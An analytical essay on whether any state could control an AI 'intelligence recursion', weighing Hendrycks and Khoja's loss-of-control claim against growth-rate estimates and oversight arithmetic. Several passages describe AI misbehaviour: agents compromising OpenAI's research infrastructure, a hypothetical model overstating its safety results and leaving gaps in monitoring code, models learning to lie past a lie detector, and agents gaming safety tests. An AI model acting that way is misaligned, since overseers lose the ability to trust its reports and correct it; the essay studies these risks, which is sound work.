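# Why no state may be able to control AI that designs its own successors

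## What an intelligence recursion is and what controlling it would mean

An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a large number of AI systems design and train their successors without human direction. No company or government had announced one by December 2026. In September 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion would bring a heightened risk that "no state will be able to control what results". They attributed this risk to the broad licence AI systems would have to design their successors and to minimal human oversight.

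"No state" takes in the state that started the recursion. It also takes in that state's allies, who in Hendrycks and Khoja's view would have good reason for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too. The wording is cautious all the same. A heightened risk could mean two per cent or eighty, and they put no figure on it. Their essay defends an earlier and blunter work. Six months before, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had called loss of control the likely result of a recursion run at full speed, and had proposed that states deter one another from such projects by threatening sabotage. (Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.)

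To judge the claim, readers need some knowledge of the work people now do in AI research and would stop doing in a recursion. They also need to know which kind of control is meant, since the word has at least three meanings in this debate.

### How developers make a new model

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's outputs. The weights don't change in ordinary use. To get a better model, developers usually train another version, and much of their work is finding out how to train it better.

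Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research and development into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. These categories contain more than sixty tasks.

A researcher may suspect that a model would reason better if it saw more worked mathematics in training. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth staff time and chips. The researcher then plans a comparison, gathers the data and writes the code, which a colleague reviews before it joins the company's shared codebase. The team trains two small models, one with the extra mathematics and one without. If the first does better, they have to work out whether the gain is real or a fluke of the test. If they conclude it is real, they use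 the idea in the main training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks while staff watch for crashes and strange behaviour. Staff then test what the finished model can do and whether it behaves dangerously, and the company's leaders decide whether to release it, hold it back or train it further.

People therefore do two kinds of work besides the labour itself. They choose which problem to work on, which results to believe and whether to spend more, and they check the code, the run and the finished model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) listed much the same chain of steps and noted that a failure at any of them can hold up the whole loop. By the company's account, people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

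The same document gives an example of that last power in use. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service that training depended on, restored it with heavier restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for deployment. In practice, human oversight means roughly that someone notices a problem and the people with authority to stop the work are still able to do so.

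Human review of an AI's work can weaken well before people let the AI direct the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models produced code faster than staff could review it, so human review had become a bottleneck. A company in that position can accept the delay or let another AI do more of the reviewing. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. The company thought its staff still had an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

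### From assistance to a recursion

Epoch AI rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The upper part of that scale is a fair way to distinguish three stages that public discussion often treats as one.

| | AI-assisted research | Research mostly done by AI under human direction | Intelligence recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
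| Who chooses the goals | People | People | AIs |
| Who does the work | People and AIs, with people fitting the pieces together | AIs, from a general instruction | AIs |
| Who checks | People, closely | People supervise, change course and approve results | AIs, with little or no human part |
| Nearest rating from Epoch AI | 2 to 3 | 4 | 5, across the whole cycle |

The ratings apply to tasks, not companies, so a laboratory can be in two columns at once. AI may do nearly all of its coding while people still decide what to build. That laboratory is not in a recursion, because the loop still includes human decisions. Epoch AI also concedes that the ratings are subjective and that future AI might make progress in ways unlike present human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

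Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied the scale to the company's own work in September 2026. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Claude led 26% of the research and development in August and that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. OpenAI's position looks similar. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, the company still called humans "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Both companies have therefore moved some of their work into the middle column, but neither has reported moving any into the last.

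Outsiders cannot easily confirm this. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it could speed up other developers. To know whether a company had crossed from the middle column to the last, a government would need better access than the public has.

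The line between those two columns also affects how much Hendrycks and Khoja are claiming. If a recursion is by definition research without people, then minimal oversight nearly follows from the definition, and only the claim that a recursion is dangerous remains to be argued. But AIs could, at least in principle, do research autonomously while people oversee it. In Anthropic's sketch of a future in which AI builds its successors, people shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that AIs run. A company could let AIs do all the work on one generation, then halt and spend a month testing the result before allowing work on the next. Under Epoch AI's ratings, that arrangement would not count as a recursion, since people would still approve the output. It is doubtful that a company in a race would accept the month's delay, or that its testers would understand what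 they were approving.

### Why the definition has a population of AIs in it

In press coverage, such as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the usual term is "recursive self-improvement". It is the older and broader expression, and it suggests a single program that edits itself and grows cleverer with each edit. (Axios told its readers that AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement. Anthropic had been more guarded: the company was not there yet, the outcome was not inevitable, and it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.)

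Hendrycks and colleagues chose the word "recursion" to shift attention from a single program that edits itself to a population of AIs that together design the next generation. This fits the way developers make models. Building a successor involves many separate tasks, many of which can be done at the same time, and a trained model is easy to copy for anyone with the chips to run the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies of it would form a research staff larger than any company could hire, working day and night. Together they would do the labour of a million researchers. That would not make research a million times faster, and Hendrycks and colleagues go on to assume only a tenfold speed-up.

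Large populations of agents already exist under human direction. 吕 reports that about 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at any moment in August 2026, passing tasks to one another through a shared messaging system and correcting one another's mistakes. Automatic monitors flagged around 100,000 conversation records a week, and after further filtering, about fifty of the highest priority reached a human reviewer. Fifty may be the right number if the filters are good, but what the reviewers see depends on those filters. Someone overseeing a single self-editing program would have less of this problem.

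The number of agents also matters for control because a fault may lie in how they work together rather than in any one of them, and testing a single copy would not reveal it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the task to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, which seems a better comparison than operating a machine with one dial.

A recursion becomes an intelligence explosion only if it keeps accelerating and quickly produces AI far beyond human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the rounds of improvement would have to come fast and not soon level off. A recursion could instead run for a year, yield somewhat better models and stall. The people who started it might have lost the habit of checking by then, but they would be dealing with systems not much stronger than those they knew.

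### Three meanings of control

"Control" can mean that people understand well enough what the AI is doing, can change its behaviour when it goes wrong, and can stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja use this meaning when they warn that developers may lose control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

In politics, "control" more often means a government's power over the company that runs the AI, such as the power to order a pause, send in inspectors or take the project over. For now, companies make most of these decisions themselves. OpenAI, for example, says it was acting on its own safety commitment when it paused in July. A state could gain this power by law or by running the project directly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed the second approach, a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence.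 Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this proposal and picture Washington using the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert.

Military planners are also concerned with whether one state can keep the result from its rivals. That requires guarding the weights and research methods against theft, and staying far enough ahead that nobody else soon builds the same thing. At the extreme, this exclusive control amounts to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, in which one state completely dominates all the others.

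A state can have power over an AI company and exclusive possession of its AI and still be unable to correct that AI. Suppose a government takes over its leading AI company, moves the staff and chips to a guarded site, and prevents any rival from obtaining the weights. Within a year, the AIs there have designed three generations of successors. The third overstates how well its own safety tests went and leaves small gaps in the monitoring software it writes, though nobody intended it to. Officials read reassuring summaries that the same models wrote and approve a fourth generation. Nobody at the site can correct the AI because nobody can tell that anything is wrong, and when the problem does become apparent, the models best able to fix it have the same fault.

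The government in this example can still control the AI in one way, by cutting off its power. As long as the models run only in its own data centres, an order to switch off the machines will stop them, so control over the company gives the government some control over the AI. But officials would have to recognise when to give the order, and it would fail if even one copy were running elsewhere.

In the opposite case, a private company could keep its AI fully correctable while its government had no say in the matter and a rival state stole the weights. No state would then control the result, but this is an old problem of corporate control and espionage, and laws and better security would go a long way towards solving it. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is about the state in the guarded compound, where the laws and security already work.

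Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways to lose control of AI, of which a recursion is the accidental one. The second is gradual dependence, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another until they can no longer realistically take them back. The third is the deliberate release of a capable AI without safeguards. These last two could happen without any AI designing a successor, whereas in a recursion the system that people have to control changes with every generation.

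## How fast the loop could run, in estimates from 1951 to 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that a recursion would make AI research ten times faster. Nobody has observed a recursion, so the figure is a guess, and guesses of this kind go back to the early years of electronic computing. For a long time they rested only on verbal arguments. More recently, economists have tried to estimate the loop's speed from data on past research, and their results disagree on whether it would accelerate or die down.

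### From Turing's warning to Bostrom's fraction

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Turing imagined keeping such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that people would feel "greatly humbled" even so. The passage doesn't describe a feedback loop, since Turing's machines outthink people but don't build better machines.

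I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been a statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, added the loop in a 1959 lecture, predicting an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good's more famous 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

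Readers easily overlook that condition. On Good's wording, people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they can do so only if it is already willing to help. Control of every later machine would then depend on the character of the first. Good had similarly said in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of another input, such as chips or data. A machine could design machines better than any engineer and still take ten years to design its successor.

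Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also changed Good's proposal slightly when they summarised it, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, as machines that make themselves smarter and then spot further opportunities to do so. Good had written about machines designing other machines, which is closer to the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject alone in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking how much more ability an AI would gain each time it used its present ability to improve AI. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and looked for evidence in human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. He wanted each side of the debate to express its view as a curve, so that people could check the curves against history and rule some out.

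A year later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the skilled effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Once the AI supplies the effort, every gain in its intelligence increases optimisation power, and the pace of growth then depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises. Nobody can measure either quantity directly, but economists already had a similar equation and had fitted it to real industries.

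### A model of the loop

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as an account of how research produces new technology. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do with it. Let R stand for research effort. Then

speed of progress = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The Greek letter λ (lambda) is the return to more research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress; if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The letter β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Developers can remove the duplicated text from their training data only once, to take an example from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling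 of A takes twice as long as the one before.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R, and dividing by A to turn speed into a rate of growth, gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, software keeps doubling at regular intervals. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers usually express this as the ratio λ/β, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1.

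The following figures are an illustration and don't come from data. The first doubling takes 6 months and λ is 1.

| β | λ/β | First three doublings | Tenth doubling alone | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 16 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 22 months | 29 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The accelerating loop reaches that point in under three years, and the slowing one takes more than twelve. After three doublings, though, they are only about six months apart. People inside the company, with an imperfect measure of software quality, might not know for the first year or so which loop they were in.

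The equation also becomes unrealistic when extended far enough. In the top row, the doublings shorten so fast that A becomes infinite after about 46 months, which is impossible for real software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that signals take time to cross a chip and that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms, so λ/β must eventually fall. They see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human level. An estimate of λ/β today therefore helps predict whether the loop would accelerate at first, but is of little use for predicting how far it would go.

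### What the data on past research show

Economists can estimate λ/β before recursion starts if they assume that human research follows the same equation. During steady growth, the ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, λ/β is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, began with image recognition. Epoch AI had found that the computing power needed to reach a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of people publishing in the field to measure effort, Epoch AI estimated λ/β at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5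 for programs that solve logical constraints. Most of these resemble today's leading models less than image recognition does.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the measurements leave out. Counting the improvements developers make after a model's main training run might double the ratio, and counting new abilities as well as efficiency gains might double it again. Their best guess was then about 1 to 4. But the historical data come from a period when researchers had more chips every year, so they cut their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is held fixed. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI could do all the research and that people did nothing to slow it down. The adjustments to the ratio are about as large as the measured value and rest mostly on judgement.

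Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, settled on 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. One of them explained in an online discussion that their figure for how far software could improve before hitting a limit came from interviewing people about how much more efficient than a brain it might become, and conceded that the true uncertainty was far wider than their simulation allowed.

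*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates a ratio of 1.9 for language models, the kind of AI that matters most here, based on a count of published papers. Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in this estimate. Language researchers borrowed an important design feature, the residual connection, from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. Counting only company research would leave out the university research that companies use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would raise the ratio.

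| Estimate | What it rests on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted, with chips growing | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | The same, with chips fixed | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
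| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training models, against company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of these central values are a little above 1, but their agreement is weaker than it looks because the same few people and datasets recur across the studies. The whole range for language models lies above 1, but only just. Only the second row accounts for the chips that experiments use.

### The compute bottleneck

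AI systems doing research would need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of these systems grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of them may be left waiting to run their tests.

Ho and Whitfill guess that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on people. In a simple model where extra labour always helps but can't fully make up for missing chips, only the labour share counts towards the loop, which means dividing λ/β by three. The estimate for language models would then drop from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the top of its range from 3.2 to roughly 1.07. All their central estimates would fall below 1, the level below which the loop dies down.

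Whether that discount is right depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the two substitute easily, researchers can get by with fewer experiments, and the original condition (λ/β above 1) applies. If they are strict complements, like drivers and lorries, adding more of one soon stops helping, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

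Whitfill and Wu used companies' spending to estimate how well computing power can substitute for researchers. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and if companies respond by buying much more of it per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. They had 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, at 2.58. By this measure, compute is not a major obstacle to a fast loop.

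They then made one change, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments it could run near the size of the company's largest models. Those models keep growing, so each such experiment needs more computing power. The elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking without more experiments produces no progress. The same 27 observations therefore support either side of the argument, depending on which measure is used.

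I would be wrong to treat the two results as equally secure.

The second estimate depends heavily on one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They calculate the number of large experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so the assumption keeps that number constant. They admit this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, later cited an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had never changed, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

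Eth and Davidson have several answers to the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers with time to spare could catch bugs before a run starts and stop it once the result is clear. They could also work at small scale, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But the first answer fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Better algorithms then make those models more powerful too, and as Whitfill and Wu observe, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The dispute therefore depends largely on the testable question of whether small experiments remain informative about big models.

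Training time is a separate obstacle, because a long training run delays the next generation however many researchers there are. Eth and Davidson think this would be more likely to delay an explosion than prevent one, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into 8 months if the figure is 75 per cent. But gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so λ/β has to stay above 1 after they are deducted.

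### Two estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, since both software efficiency and research inputs had roughly tripled each year. They calculated that for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capability would have to raise developers' research productivity by 15 per cent. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

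Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. That is 9 per cent per point, below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. But they also believe that each new point raises productivity by more than the last, so the average could understate the current rate, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

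Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality, so that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research a chip yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. Otherwise the work that only people can do delays the rest, or a fixed supply of AI labour is spread more and more thinly as the number of tasks grows.

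The share of tasks seems to be growing quickly enough, but efficiency growth is close to the threshold. At a given level of performance, AI becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while the staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives the 1.07 in the table. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs and found that both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, but warns against reading this as a probability. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ tenfold. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest gains did.

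This model leaves out experiments. Counting compute as a research input, with Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates, lowers 1.07 to about 0.8. Tadepalli's model also leaves some tasks to people no matter how good AI becomes, so it describes the approach to recursion better than recursion itself.

### Fast progress without an explosion

A ratio below 1 means that progress slows over time, but it could still be very fast at first. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which λ/β is 0.9 and the first doubling after full automation takes three days. Software would then double about 30 times in the first year. Overall AI capacity, including gains from chips, now doubles roughly 6 times a year, so that first year would bring about five years of progress at the current pace. The second year would bring another year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's.

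With a ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and the first year brings roughly a 30-fold improvement. That is similar to today's pace, but it would come from software alone and from systems already able to do all AI research. With a ratio of 3 and the same first month, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

The three-day start is an assumption, and the standard model makes such starts look easier than they are because it doesn't limit how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers like Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, since some experiments have to finish before others can begin. The loop would slow further if people insisted on reviewing each generation.

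Software can also improve rapidly without AI becoming much more intelligent. These studies measure, in large part, the falling cost of AI. Cheaper AI allows more copies to run, but even endless copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would change little. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work with easily checked results, such as code optimisation, before it speeds up the search for new ideas. Progress could therefore come in a spurt that ends when the easy gains run out. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast.

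Still, if Eth and Davidson are right, a government that froze the supply of chips on the day AI took over the research might not stop progress, because software improvements alone could sustain about today's pace for a year or so.

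## The 2025 argument that humans would lose control by default

An estimate of the loop's speed doesn't settle whether anyone could steer it, because people can lose control of a slow process or keep control of a fast one. In little more than a page of their March 2025 strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that if people start the loop at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing technical safeguards.

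That claim applies to a recursion that runs as fast as it can with the safeguards of early 2025. The outcome might differ if people deliberately slowed the recursion or had better safeguards. The same work later lists measures that a recursion project could adopt, but calls such a project ill-advised for now.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers build one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and run 10,000 copies of it.
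2. Even if this makes AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress takes a year.
3. Progress at that speed may be more than people can understand or oversee.
4. To control a recursion, people have to control its first step, and present safeguards offer only limited reliability.
5. Nobody can repeatedly test the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster itself.
6. If people lose control, they can't go back to a safer arrangement.
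7. So a full-speed recursion will very probably end in loss of control.

The copies and the tenfold figure are assumptions, and the decade in a year follows from them by arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues argue most fully that present safeguards are weak. Developers grow models more than they design them, and find out afterwards what a model can do. Rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones may change a model's behaviour without changing its underlying preferences, which they compare to teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board. Other methods act directly on a model's internal workings. They think developers can use both kinds of method to control today's individual models reasonably well, though the methods remain "only moderately dependable". This fairly mild verdict becomes alarming only when combined with the steps that follow it, because moderate dependability is a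 poor basis for something people can try only once.

The point about testing is hard to dispute, since nobody can run a full-scale test of the tenth generation without building it. Developers can still run small tests with weaker models, but how much they learn depends on whether strong models fail in the same ways as weak ones. This resembles the open question of whether small experiments remain informative about big models.

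Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assert, with little argument, that humans could not regain control once they lost it. They compare humans to three-year-olds trying to contain an adult, and cite a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But developers keep old weights, so they can delete a bad model and restart from an earlier one as long as they control the machines. They lose that option if the AI can stop them or has escaped to other computers. A fault in a sealed data centre is therefore reversible unless it goes unnoticed for too long, and the argument needs a reason to expect that it would go unnoticed.

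The steps of the argument show that people could lose control and would have few chances to learn from mistakes. Concluding that loss of control is "highly likely" also requires assuming that a poorly supervised recursion would go wrong more often than not. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a possible reason to assume this. They hold that training gives models preferences nobody programmed, and report that OpenAI's GPT-4o, left uncorrected, valued the existence of an OpenAI model above the life of a middle-class American. That preference is disturbing, but it is far from resisting shutdown, and they say developers can correct such preferences tolerably well in a single model. They give no probability of losing control and no model for calculating one. The "heightened risk" that Hendrycks and Khoja wrote of six months later is closer to what the argument supports.

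### What oversight costs in speed

The step from fast progress to poor oversight gets only a sentence or two in the original, but simple arithmetic makes it stronger. Let h be the share of the original research work that people still do, counted in the time it used to take them. AIs do the rest 100 times faster. If the two kinds of work have to take turns, then

total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1−h)/100)

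Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they can speed up only part of it.

| Share of the original work people still do | Total speed-up | Time needed for ten years' work | Time people's part takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 years | Nearly all of it |
| 10% | 9 | 13 months | 12 months |
| 9% | 10 | 12 months | 11 months |
| 1% | 50 | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
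| None | 100 | 1.2 months | None |

At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues assume, people could still do about 9 per cent of the work. They would be busy for eleven months of the year, and the machines would be idle for most of that time. Replacing these AIs with ones that work at 1,000 times human pace would raise the overall speed-up only from 10 times to about 11, while halving the human share of the work would raise it to 18. So even a manager who valued oversight would find that the people doing it were the main cause of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues call thorough human review a final backstop and concede that it works by "capping machine speed at human speed".

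The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes a laboratory where hundreds of thousands of agents do in two weeks what used to take two years. The head of research receives each new report before finishing the last one. This 52-fold speed-up leaves people less than 1 per cent of the original work. Piper objects that there isn't enough human attention to monitor so many AI researchers, and that people would rely on summaries written by an AI nobody is sure they can trust.

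The conflict is less severe when work takes less time to check than to do. If reviewers need a tenth of the time the work would have taken, people can check everything and research still goes about nine times faster. Some work is much quicker to check than that. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing fixed correctness tests. By April 2026 Claude was achieving a 52-fold speed-up, which anyone could confirm by timing the program. At the other extreme, an AI might invent a training method that makes models slightly more inclined to hide their mistakes, and people could take longer to discover this effect than they would have taken to invent the method.

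AIs that work at 100 times human pace, with no people in the loop, should make research 100 times faster, but Hendrycks and colleagues assume only a tenfold speedup and don't explain the difference. If the reason is a shortage of chips, so that AIs spend most of their time waiting for experiments, people could read results during the wait without slowing the research much. They would have a year to check ten years of research, so their oversight would be weak, but nobody would have much reason to remove them from the loop.

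### How faults could build up over generations

In recursive self-improvement, AIs that people only partly control design the next generation. Anthropic expressed a related fear in June 2026, warning that the rare misalignment in today's models could keep "growing more frequent but less understood" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*).

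Small risks of losing control add up over many generations of AI. As a rough illustration, suppose that a decade's progress takes twenty generations and that people have a 99 per cent chance of keeping control in each. Their chance of still having control at the end is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance per generation, the chance at the end falls to 36 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of keeping control through all twenty would require a chance of about 99.5 per cent in each.

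All this assumes that failures are permanent and that they are independent, like separate throws of a die. Either assumption could be wrong. The invented figures below show how much the answer depends on the pattern of failure.

| How often people lose control | Chance they still have it after twenty generations |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time in every generation | 82% |
| 5% of the time in every generation | 36% |
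| 5% at first, then half as often in each new generation | 90% |
| 1% at first, then one percentage point more in each new generation | 10% |
| Even odds between safeguards that never fail and safeguards that fail 10% of the time | 56% |

The bottom row has the same first-generation risk as the second row, 5 per cent, yet people do much better in it. Developers would probably reuse most of their safeguards from one generation to the next. Sound safeguards would keep working, while flawed ones would eventually let a model through. Because failures share a cause, the chance of a long run without any is higher than simple multiplication gives. Developers would also gain some confidence from each generation that passed without trouble, but only if trouble would be visible, since a model that conceals its faults leaves the same record as one that has none.

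Within a single generation, thousands of copies of one model have the same weights and so tend to have the same blind spots. If two unrelated reviewers each miss one flaw in ten, they will both miss about one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model might both miss one in ten. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its Claude website and found that an automated Claude review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so the review is valuable because Claude evidently makes different mistakes from theirs. It is unclear how much of that benefit remains when Claude both writes and reviews the code.

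In the middle rows, which are the most relevant to the dispute, developers who begin with a 5 per cent risk and halve it each time end up far safer than developers who begin with 1 per cent and let it rise gradually. The quality of the initial safeguards, which Hendrycks and colleagues stress, therefore matters less than whether those safeguards later improve or weaken.

Correcting failures changes the result just as much. If people catch and correct nine failures in ten before the next generation begins, a 5 per cent failure rate has the same effect as a 0.5 per cent rate, and their chance of keeping control through twenty generations rises from 36 per cent to 90 per cent. The claim that there is no way back therefore matters in practice, because if it is true of most failures, the rows showing a low chance of keeping control apply.

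### Why Hendrycks and colleagues call this a wicked problem

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should first find a reliable way to control AI and then run the recursion. They distinguish tame problems, which have clear boundaries and a clear test of success, from "wicked" ones, a term from planning theory for problems with vague requirements, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Getting a current model to follow instructions is a tame problem in this sense, while steering a population of AIs that keeps changing is a wicked one.

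Suppose developers build a monitor that detects when a model is lying, and then train the next generation until the monitor stops raising alarms. They may have trained the model to be honest, or to lie in a way the monitor can't detect. To find out which, they need a new monitor, and training against that one would create the same problem. Each step could help, but they can never stop checking.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend a process modeled on safety engineering in chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Developers would shape each model's values and abilities, confine it, monitor it, hire people to attack the whole arrangement to find unforeseen failures, and upgrade everything as the AIs changed. The researchers expect these measures, layered together, to lower the risk without removing it.

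They also think that methods made for one AI won't be enough for a population of AIs, because well-meaning members of a large organisation can together cause harm that none of them intended. A research staff made up of AIs could quite easily do this. For example, one group of agents might write the safety tests, while a second trains models to score well on them and a third drops any test on which every model gets full marks, because it no longer distinguishes between models. Each group would be doing what people asked of it, but after several rounds the laboratory would have models that are very good at passing tests and no test that could reveal a problem.

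A population of AIs also has advantages. The AIs can inspect one another's code and data, so one that tried to deceive people would have to avoid detection by the others. Hendrycks and colleagues include such inspection among their measures.

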